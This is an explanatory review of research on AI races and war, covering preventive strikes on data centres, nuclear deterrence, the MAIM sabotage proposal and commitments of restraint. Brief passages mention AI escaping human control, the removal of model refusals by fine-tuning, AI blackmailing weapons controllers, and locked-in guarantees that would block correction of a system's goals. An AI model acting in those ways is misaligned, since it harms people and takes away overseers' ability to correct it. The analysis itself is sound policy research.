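Some Americans argue that the United States must build superintelligence before China does, because the first country to have it could dominate all the others. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise for the sake of argument and conclude that it could also give China a reason to attack. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, China would have as much reason to fear American superintelligence as America has to fear China's, and attacking American data centres or chip factories could be a rational way to prevent it.

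Katzke and Futerman think a country could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war only under unlikely conditions. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. The project might stay secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also not attack because they expected to win the race, but then the race would have to be close enough for the country to lose it.

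Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that an attack on the United States could bring nuclear retaliation, which would be as bad as the danger the attack was meant to avert. But a government might believe it could keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike limited. It would also feel pressure to act early, because an attack after the rival had gained a decisive advantage would come too late. American advocates may add to the fear. Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Dario Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

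This argument is compatible with RAND's low estimate, because Katzke and Futerman describe what would follow if the assumptions behind racing were true, while Burdette and Demelash judge how likely the conditions for an attack are to occur together. Someone who expects AI to improve armies gradually can reject those assumptions and still want the United States to keep its general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman say does not require a race to superintelligence. Their argument is a problem mainly for people who believe both that superintelligence would bring world dominance and that racing towards it is safe.

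Rendall and colleagues agree that racing is dangerous, but they focus more on how a crisis could escalate. A nuclear state that was losing ground might hand launch decisions to AI so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", for a similar purpose. An AI launch system could make mistakes that people would not, and an enemy might manipulate it. War could then begin without any government deciding on a preventive attack, so RAND's estimate does not cover all of the danger.

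They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American effort to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

### Would AI really overturn the balance of power?

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon accepts that AGI could transform economies and armies but doubts that it would let one nuclear power conquer another. Nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If America's existing superiority does not allow it to overthrow the North Korean government, faster economic growth would not help much either.

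A country with AGI could escape this situation only by destroying almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stopping almost all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. No AI system, however intelligent, can estimate the odds well without evidence. The defender could also use decoys to make the task harder. A cyberattack on the defender's command systems might work temporarily, but the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Defenders could also disconnect more of these systems from outside networks.

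A perfect missile defence would be at least as hard to build. The enemy could send more missiles, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid using missiles. Fearon suggests that a desperate government could smuggle in small nuclear devices, just as smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take the danger to nuclear deterrence more seriously. Autonomous weapons might disable command centres very quickly, and better intelligence analysis might reveal where warheads and submarines are. A country that feared a disabling strike might keep its forces ready to launch immediately, and then mistake an ambiguous signal for an attack.

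Fearon accepts that AGI might make a first strike against today's forces somewhat more likely to succeed. He expects the threatened country to respond by hiding its weapons or building more, which would be costly and could create new dangers. A sudden intelligence explosion might leave little time for this, but the attacker would also need time to build new weapons and train its forces to use them.

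He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he doubts nuclear war would then be among the five most serious problems. He worries most that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust throughout a society.

Fearon's essay gives a strong reason to doubt that advanced AI would give a state a decisive strategic advantage over a country with secure nuclear forces. It is less reassuring for countries without them. He expects better targeting to help defenders more than attackers overall, but accepts that AGI could help a country seize disputed territory, and mentions a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. A country can also lose a great deal without being invaded. Its government might fear that its industries would collapse or that foreign propaganda would turn its citizens against it, and nuclear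 weapons are a poor defence against either.

In the worked example, a secure nuclear force would prevent the declining state's position from collapsing. If that state could still insist on terms worth 4 next year, peace would be worth up to 4.6 to it, and it would have no reason to attack.

### How a false belief could still cause a war

Even if Fearon is right, a mistaken fear of AI could lead to an attack. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that the speed of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than what leaders believe about it. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought that American AI was about to make their missiles useless, only the harm they would suffer in a war could deter them from attacking, and a frightened government might underestimate that harm as well.

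Beliefs could also make an attack less likely. Mueller points out that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, expecting to make better use of it. Bombing American laboratories would then destroy the research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that the US government could control what a private American company had built.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American AI projects closely, because the United States probably cannot keep Chinese spies out of them. China should therefore have fairly accurate beliefs about them. But the paper notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. This reduces the danger of an attack for now. If a breakthrough suddenly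 ended that scepticism, China would expect a large and rapid shift in power, and Powell's theory predicts war under those conditions.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because companies and governments neglect safety and security when they hurry. Commitment problems are another reason to prefer a slower pace, since states can adjust more easily to gradual changes in power than to sudden ones. At any speed, openness would reduce the risk of an attack if it corrected exaggerated fears, but would increase the risk if it showed that the fears were justified.

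### Wars that begin between smaller powers

Most of this debate is about the United States and China attacking each other directly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers have neglected wars that begin elsewhere, including civil wars and wars between smaller states. Such wars are common. One count found 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

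A smaller war could spread if great powers supported opposite sides. Kempkey and colleagues break this risk into four factors and multiply them: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often efforts to calm the situation fail. They give no figures for these factors, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose 20 smaller wars begin in a decade, great powers take opposing sides in a fifth of them, a tenth of those come close to a wider war, and diplomacy fails in one case in 20. The risk of a great-power war is then about 2 per cent. If AI doubled both the share that came close and the rate at which diplomacy failed, the risk would rise to about 8 per cent.

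AI could lead one state to attack another by speeding up decisions. During the Cold War, the superpowers often had hours to decide how to respond, and each could restrain the forces it sponsored or deny responsibility for what they did. Autonomous weapons could leave less time and make denial harder. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea, India and Pakistan, and Sudan especially risky. They rate direct escalation as only "somewhat likely" to increase the danger of great-power war, because AI might also improve crisis management.

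Smaller wars could also harm relations between great powers without drawing them in. Fake videos and other disinformation could make leaders doubt each other's messages in a crisis, and countries that changed sides could upset existing alliances. Armies use these wars to test AI weapons. If a weapon succeeded, a distant government could conclude that it was falling behind and come to fear the kind of power shift that Fearon and Powell described.

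Kempkey and colleagues rated how confident they were that a risk would rise, not how much it would rise. They assumed that smaller states and armed groups will get access to capable AI. They did not estimate the risk of a war that begins directly between great powers, so they cannot say whether it is larger than the risks they rated. The Cold War produced many proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of direct war to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded, but the record is also consistent with a low risk of such a war.

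### Data centres as military targets

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of an ongoing war with the United States. There is no good reason to think that fear of advanced AI motivated the strikes. Amazon rents out the centres' computing power to many kinds of business, and destroying a few centres in the Gulf would do little to stop American companies from training their best models elsewhere.

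The strikes are therefore poor evidence that states will attack to prevent a rival from building AGI. They fit Mueller's suggestion from the year before that a country might attack AI facilities during a war about something else. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China or the United States might strike the other's data centres to weaken its economy or force it to negotiate. As armies and businesses come to depend on AI, such attacks will become more useful, whatever either side believes about superintelligence.

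Countries that host American data centres share the danger. Companies have planned large AI facilities in the Gulf, attracted by cheap energy and local investment. Burdette and Demelash recommend building in several countries, which makes it harder for an enemy to destroy every facility at once. But this may also put some facilities within range of enemies that could not reach the United States.

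In 2026, an analyst named Stokes argued that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before China had developed AGI. American agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. Although Stokes argued only for considering strikes, Chinese officials who read the argument might reasonably start to protect their data centres or plan a response.

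Strikes of this kind would also face a legal problem. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war, fought because an enemy is about to attack, may be lawful, but a preventive war usually is not. Training a powerful model would not in itself mean that China was about to attack, so a strike on those grounds alone would be preventive.

Katzke and Futerman worried about Chinese or Russian attacks on American facilities, while Stokes discussed an American attack on Chinese ones. If the United States developed AGI first and wanted to remain the only country with it, this is the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash would consider relatively more likely.

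## Can threats of sabotage keep the peace between AI powers?

The threat of attack by a rival could deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. In March 2025 three Americans proposed a national strategy centred on this idea: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

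### A prediction and a recommendation

As Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, MAIM is partly a prediction that great powers will sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. The rival could use its system to dominate everyone else. It could also lose control of the system and endanger every country, so even its allies would have a reason to object. States would start with covert interference and might go as far as missile strikes if milder measures failed.

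It is unclear whether this has already begun. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the situation AI powers are already in, while its companion article in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says it will become the default as governments recognise the danger. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), asks why nobody had yet seen such threats or sabotage, apart from export controls. MIRI is a research institute whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed in 2023 that countries agree to halt frontier AI and be willing to bomb data centres that broke the agreement.

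MAIM is also a recommendation. If states are going to threaten each other's projects anyway, Hendrycks and colleagues want them to do it in an orderly way. Governments would say which projects they could not tolerate and agree on a ladder of responses, from mild to severe. They would build data centres far from cities and let rivals check what they were used for. They would also avoid protecting the centres so well that sabotage became impossible.

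Oscar Delaney separated the two claims in December 2025 in his paper for IAPS, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. His version has three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months.
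3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The predictive conclusion is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. The normative conclusion is that people should try to get both countries to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, because this is the safest likely path.

Besides the three premises, the second conclusion depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely engineers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse it would be for one country to control the future than for two to share it. Someone who thinks safety requires a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while a person who fears nuclear war above all might agree with the prediction and still want to prevent it from coming true.

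### Why nuclear deterrence can wait and MAIM cannot

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | The attacker's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI project, and perhaps other assets if that fails |
| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival has superintelligence |
| Observation | Radar and satellites can detect missiles in flight | Spies or inspectors must work out how far research has got |
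| Recovery | The country might never recover | Developers may be able to rebuild and continue |

A nuclear power can tolerate a rival's weapons because it expects to be able to retaliate after an attack. Its rival knows this and has nothing to gain by striking first. If a rival's superintelligence could remove the ability to retaliate, which Fearon thinks unlikely, a state that waited for proof of this would act too late. Under MAIM, a state therefore has to act on a forecast of what its rival's AI will be able to do.

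In a crisis, a government that is unsure what its rival is doing can usually wait safely under nuclear deterrence, but under MAIM it could lose everything by waiting, so doubt gives it a reason to attack. Mazarr therefore objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, in which peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other.

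In September 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They say that they used the nuclear comparison as a teaching aid and that MAIM does not depend on it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM requires no retaliation, and it can work even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because a developer that expects sabotage has less reason to start. It also has to last only some years, until states can set up a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

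This is a good answer to critics who only list the differences between MAIM and MAD. But Iran is a discouraging example. Unlike China, it had no nuclear weapons, and the United States still ended up at war with it.

### Can a state see what its rival is building?

China would fear an American lead only if it expected the lead to be large. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal models it could not build. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did AI research without human help. If this made research ten times faster, a country that started six months early would do what used to be five years of research before its rival began.

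The first premise holds only if AI advances neither too quickly nor too slowly. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days, China might not notice in time. If it took decades, China could catch up and would have less to fear. Delaney thinks months or years is more likely. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress in some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one country control over the rest. He adds that Chinese experts mostly seem to expect a gradual contest too.

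Even a worried government might watch the wrong things. Data centres and chip purchases are relatively easy to track, but a new algorithm may be known only to a few researchers. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it for much less than leading American models cost, partly through better algorithms, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. But R1 roughly matched an American model from the previous year, so it does not show that a country could reach superintelligence without enormous data centres.

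Arnold distinguishes between missing a real bid for dominance and mistaking an ordinary project, such as a national cloud computing service, for one. The second error could be common even with good spies. Suppose that 2 of a rival's 100 large computing projects are bids for dominance, and that analysts recognise 90 per cent of real bids but wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless projects. They would flag about two real bids and ten harmless projects, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever real bids are rare.

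Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They want inspections and devices that verify where chips are, and say the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to agree to them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and detecting it would require the inspections.

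Ordinary spying can break the circle if it is good enough at the start. Hendrycks and Khoja have some grounds for thinking it is, since security at most AI laboratories is poor. But a spy with that access can also steal the technology, and the developer can't easily tell whether the spy is there to watch or to steal. MAIM also gives states a reason to want security to stay imperfect. Delaney notes that its supporters might ask American developers not to adopt the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing. Criminals and other governments would benefit from the same weakness.

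### Where is the red line?

AI improves a little at a time, whereas a nuclear launch is an obvious event. A country could use a tactic strategists call salami slicing, in which it keeps making its training runs slightly larger without ever giving its rival a clear occasion to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation with full autonomy. This is clearer than a red line at "AGI", which people define differently. But engineers already use AI to help build AI, and full autonomy could arrive through many small reductions in human work. A foreign government would have to judge when humans had stopped contributing significantly, perhaps from intercepted messages and electricity use.

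Abecassis also thinks this red line comes too late. The step from permitted software development to an automated research programme might be short, and some people think the programme could succeed before anyone stopped it. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model can do, and they can add abilities after training it.

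Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying how devastating it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" work in a similar way. If a government misunderstood the line, a mild act of sabotage could warn it before anything worse happened.

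Ambiguity probably does discourage some behaviour, but deterring cyberattacks this way is easier than deterring AI development. A government knows when it is attacking another country's power grid, but it might not know that its rival regards a new AI model as an attack, especially if its own companies see the model as a commercial product. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM works only if key decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who had never accepted the idea could mistake a warning for unprovoked aggression.

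Abecassis would set the limit earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are much easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But an earlier limit would also require states to give up or delay many harmless uses of AI, and they might resist one that applied long before the danger was obvious.

### Would sabotage delay a project by enough?

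Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial makes an action unlikely to succeed, as when a country arms an ally against invasion. Punishment threatens to harm the actor even if the action succeeds, as with economic sanctions. MAIM starts with denial, since its basic threat is that the AI project will fail.

Sabotage might not be reliable enough for threats of it to keep the peace between AI powers. Developers keep earlier copies of their models, so they could restore one after an attack. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI companies also use different kinds of hardware in different places, which makes it harder to disable everything with one attack. Abecassis concludes that sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it.

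Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is currently unusually easy to disrupt. The most advanced training needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. The chips come from a fragile supply chain that a powerful state could interrupt for months or years. A country could protect its data centres and chip supply, but doing so would slow its own progress. Delaney adds that even a false claim of tampering might make a government afraid to trust its models with military tasks.

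Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. The state would lose about as much by giving up the project as by having it successfully sabotaged, so it may as well continue unless sabotage is nearly certain to work.

A threat of sabotage may fail to deter a state even if the sabotage would halve its chance of success. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state and the project costs 10. If a rival's sabotage cuts the chance of success from 80 per cent to 40, the state still expects to gain 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Sabotage would have to push the chance below 10 per cent before the state expected to lose by trying. Alternatively, the rival could threaten to do more than 30 units of damage elsewhere, but this would be deterrence by punishment, which is usually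 more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can work without stopping development altogether. It could make racing less attractive and push developers away from the riskiest methods. In the same example, if rivals would tolerate a slower project with more human oversight, and that project was worth 40 to the state, the state would choose it over the 30 it expects from racing. MAIM is therefore more plausible as a way to influence how states build advanced AI than as a way to make them stop. For this to work, rivals must be able to tell the tolerated project from the forbidden one, and must leave the tolerated one alone.

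### Would an attack escalate?

Fear of retaliation could deter a state from sabotaging its rival. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance, which may never come, rather than immediate nuclear war. An American government that wanted to race could encourage this choice by threatening massive retaliation and by hiding and protecting its data centres.

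MAIM's supporters therefore face a trade-off, since the attacks that would delay a project longest are also the most likely to start a war. Mazarr says neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably answer that an attacker needs to disable only the few sites capable of the most advanced work. That answer would be weaker if such work spread to more sites.

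Their main reply is the escalation ladder. A state that starts with mild sabotage can show that it is serious and leave its rival time to negotiate. Remote data centres would reduce deaths if the dispute escalated. The ladder is better than a surprise missile strike, but it works only if the victim recognises an attack as a warning with a limited purpose. As Delaney points out, AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack might look like the start of a wider war.

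Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other so nervously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* criticises MAIM but agrees that racing also increases the risk of escalation. There are, however, alternatives to both MAIM and a race. Mazarr favours mutual restraint and protection against attack, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make AI infrastructure resilient. Such protection conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on keeping each side's projects vulnerable.

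The United States might back down. Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could make a retreat easier by limiting its own AI development in return, and the president could present the slowdown as a safety measure. But China has a history of issuing "final warnings" and then doing little, so American officials might think it was bluffing. They might also fear looking weak. Both governments would find it harder to give way if they had publicly promised not to.

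The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja use those terms for a bid for total dominance, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. Until then, the usual legal objection to preventive war would apply to bombing a data centre.

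### Interference without a stable peace

Delaney put the chance of his first premise at about 70 per cent, and the chance of each later premise, if the earlier ones hold, at about 60 per cent. Multiplying them gives about 25 per cent for the predictive version of MAIM. By his estimates, there is a 42 per cent chance that China would both fear American dominance and delay American AI by at least six months. That includes a 17 per cent chance that China would sabotage American projects and the United States would refuse to back down.

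These figures are one analyst's guesses, and the premises affect each other, since China would be less likely to act if it expected fierce retaliation. But they show why evidence that states sabotage rivals' AI projects would not be evidence that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace. The prediction that states will interfere with these projects rests on few assumptions, because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, and they need no agreed red line to do so. Delaney's figures do not count interference that delays a project by less than six months.

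The claim that threats of sabotage would keep the peace is much weaker, because governments would need years of good information about each other's research and, throughout that time, a way to cause serious delay without starting a war. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any such balance will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what states have to watch. It also warns that a long standoff could make AI itself more dangerous, since each state would want systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals. Supporters can answer that a slower pace would give researchers more time to make those systems safe.

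Some of the advice is useful even to people who reject MAIM. Delaney recommends research on verification regardless of whether states should threaten sabotage, because any agreement to slow AI development would need verification. Governments could also prevent mistakes by discussing which projects alarm them. Neither step requires a state to leave its data centres open to attack.

Nobody has tested a full MAIM standoff, but Abecassis has seen something like it in tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen a game in which sabotage or even missile strikes stopped AI development.

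## Can a leading state convince its rivals that it will not dominate them?

A state that is ahead in AI could try to remove its rivals' reason to attack, instead of deterring them. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. Their main case is the United States, which would commit not to threaten the survival of other states even if its AI made that easy. It could still continue building AI and keep its lead.

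Patell and Guest argue that the United States would be acting in its own interest by reassuring China, though some Americans would see this as a favour to China. They reason that a war with China would do the United States severe harm even if it won. During the Cold War, American planners sometimes designed their nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

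### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A leading state's promise not to dominate its rivals is hard to believe, because the state could profit from breaking it once it was strong enough. Advanced AI makes this commitment problem worse in two ways.

One obstacle is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might mean little after AI had made it far richer and stronger. Forfeiting $500 billion for breaking its word would be a serious loss now, but an economy ten times as large could easily absorb it. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of good behaviour later, because other countries can punish the United States now but might not be able to then.

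The other is the type shift problem. In signalling theory, a state's "type" means the characteristics that other states cannot see, in this case how much it would want to dominate them. Standard models assume a state's type never changes, but elections bring in new governments, and a leader who never wanted to dominate anyone might reconsider once it became possible. No official has ever held that much power, so rivals have no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

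### Which commitments could an aggressive state fake?

States can try to make a promise believable in several ways, which differ mainly in when the state pays and whether keeping the promise saves it money.

| Commitment | When the state pays | Example | Could an aggressive state imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public promise to respect other states' sovereignty | Yes, unless breaking the promise would cost more than dominance is worth |
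| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base in an ally's country | Yes |
| Installment cost | Over future years, whatever it does | Running that base | Yes |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for good behaviour | Leaving AI chips with a third party | Yes, but it would lose by breaking its promise if the deposit were large enough |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the ability to dominate | AI systems that refuse to help destroy another state | Only by deceiving its rivals about its systems |

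Patell and Guest compare the costly signals in a simple game. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The leading state sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. In an example with invented numbers, each state would lose 10 in a war, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one.

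Suppose the leading state tries to prove its restraint by spending money it cannot get back. A restrained state would spend up to 10, since that is what war would cost it. An aggressive state would spend up to 110, because it would avoid the war and then gain 100 from dominance. The aggressive state would match any sum a restrained state would spend, so the rival could not tell from the spending which kind of state it faced.

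Sunk costs make threats more credible than they make promises of restraint. Building a base in an ally's country can show that a state will fight for that ally, because a state that cared less might not think the base worth the expense. But when a state promises restraint, it has the most to gain from being believed if it is lying. Spreading the payments over future years doesn't help, because the state pays the same whether or not it keeps its promise.

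A reducible cost, which a state recovers if it keeps its promise, can change what an aggressive state does. Suppose the leading state deposits 120 with a third party and loses the deposit if it dominates its rival. An aggressive state that would gain 100 from dominance would then lose 20 overall by breaking its promise. If the deposit were only 60, it would gain 40. To deter an aggressive state, the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from dominance, and nobody knows how to estimate that gain.

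The same condition applies to a public promise, where the penalty is a damaged reputation. That penalty probably falls well short of meeting it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States benefited, and foreign governments might no longer have the power to punish one.

These penalties usually do not reveal whether a state is aggressive, since both kinds of state would accept them and then restrain themselves. If the penalty is large enough, the rival doesn't need to know. The one exception in the model is that an aggressive state that was very afraid of being overtaken might prefer war now to a deposit that stopped it from using its advantage, and refusing the deposit would reveal that it was aggressive.

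A large enough deposit should also keep restraining a state after its government changes. In Patell and Guest's appendix, a rival attacks because it thinks a restrained state could turn aggressive later, but this result holds only if the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive state. The remaining danger is that a future leader will want dominance more than anyone expected when the deposit was set.

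### What a government could do now

Diplomacy is the easiest measure to take. Private assurances are easy to give, so they prove little, but repeated meetings let each government see what the other consistently cares about. They also help the United States learn whether its other commitments have convinced China. Without these meetings, it might not find out that those commitments had failed until China attacked.

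A less familiar idea is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty by signing the United Nations Charter, and it made the same promise to China in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Developers could train their models to refuse to help break those promises. This is one version of a wider proposal for AI that follows the law. Anyone who has a copy of a model can cheaply remove such refusals with further training, so Patell and Guest would add rules about the specification. These could include a public process for changing it, audits whenever someone removed a safeguard, and tight limits on who could use the altered model.

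This proposal appeared on 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth threatened Anthropic for keeping two limits on military uses of Claude. A sovereignty rule could restrict the Pentagon much more than those limits did. Chinese analysts who followed the dispute have good reason to doubt that the Pentagon would keep such a rule during a war.

Engineers have also proposed chips that would stop an AI system from acquiring especially threatening abilities, though they say the technology might need several years of development. But a system that could not design weapons might still make discoveries in physics or biology that people then used to build them. Blocking all such research would give up much of the value of advanced AI.

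Internal checks would make it harder for a president to order an attack alone. Under current law, presidents have sometimes used force without asking Congress first, reported it within 48 hours, and treated the operation as too limited to count as war. An AI-enabled attack might be over before Congress met. Reform would need careful wording, because an attack by autonomous systems could fall outside a law written for conventional forces. A 2014 bill, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such an attack might meet neither condition. Congress could also narrow the exceptions that let presidents tell only a few of its members about covert operations, or require fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI.

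Appointing officials with a record of caution would reassure rivals a little, but only while those officials stayed in office. Announcing new rules for AI weapons is also risky, because rivals could conclude that the United States will soon have such weapons.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest think stronger mechanisms might be worth considering if the danger of war became severe, although they doubt the United States would accept them today.

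An escrow would put the reducible cost into practice. A third party would hold valuable US property and release it only if the United States kept its promise. But once the United States had its property back, it could attack. One solution is for the United States to leave AI chips in a foreign country indefinitely and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

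The host would have to be willing to do this and able to act before American forces stopped it. The Gulf states where American companies plan large data centres would be poor hosts because they depend on American weapons. To attack its main target, the United States would still have to attack the host at the same time, which is harder than attacking only one of them. The power shift problem also remains, because chips that are valuable today could be cheap in an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

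Automatic degradation would replace the third party with a mechanism that locked or destroyed important American assets if it detected an American first strike (an attack designed to prevent retaliation). It might, for example, cut the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. If one party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

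A false alarm could be disastrous, and China would have a reason to cause one by faking evidence of an attack. A human override would reduce that risk, but the United States could then use the override to escape the penalty.

A related proposal is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Their owner might fake an attack so that they can fire, and an enemy might prevent them from detecting a real one. A limit based on location would be simpler and harder to get around, because it would depend only on where the weapon was. For example, a missile could disable itself when it enters Chinese airspace. But China would still worry about every American weapon without the limit.

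### Inspection and successor systems

Guarantees about AI systems reassure a rival only if the rival can check them. China would have to confirm that the American systems it knew about could not or would not help destroy it, and that no others existed. Checking the known systems would be difficult because American developers would not want to reveal how the systems work, and someone could alter a model after the inspection. Ruling out hidden systems might require China to track large numbers of chips inside the United States. Even an honest American government could refuse such inspections to protect its secrets, so China could not easily tell whether a refusal was a sign of dishonesty.

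A guarantee might also last only one generation of AI, because a system that refused to attack China could still help engineers build a successor that would. Patell and Guest consider training each system to work only on successors that carry the same guarantee, but engineers cannot yet reliably control the behaviour of a single model, let alone a long series.

A guarantee that survived every change to an AI system would partly prevent people from correcting the system's goals if they discovered a mistake. The same technique could also make a badly or maliciously chosen rule permanent.

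### When partial reassurance is enough

These difficulties are most serious if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it to destroy the Chinese state. But China's leaders could doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that an American government would use it that way. If they do, Patell and Guest argue, the United States only has to make an attack somewhat less attractive.

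In this model, a rival attacks when the chance of being dominated is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination. If China's loss would be 10 from war and 100 from domination, it would attack once the chance exceeded 10 per cent. Suppose China gives each of the three possibilities a 50 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones come true. The overall chance of domination is then 12.5 per cent, so China attacks. If diplomacy and legal checks lowered the chance of the third possibility from 50 to 35 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 9 per cent and China would hold back. If China were certain of the first two, it would hold back only if the chance of the third were no higher than 10 per cent.

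These numbers are also invented, and they are based on the assumption that an attack would remove the danger for good. But they show why combining weak measures may be worthwhile even if no single one would convince a frightened rival. The reassurance also doesn't have to last forever. If China expected to catch up in five years, it would need to trust the United States only until then.

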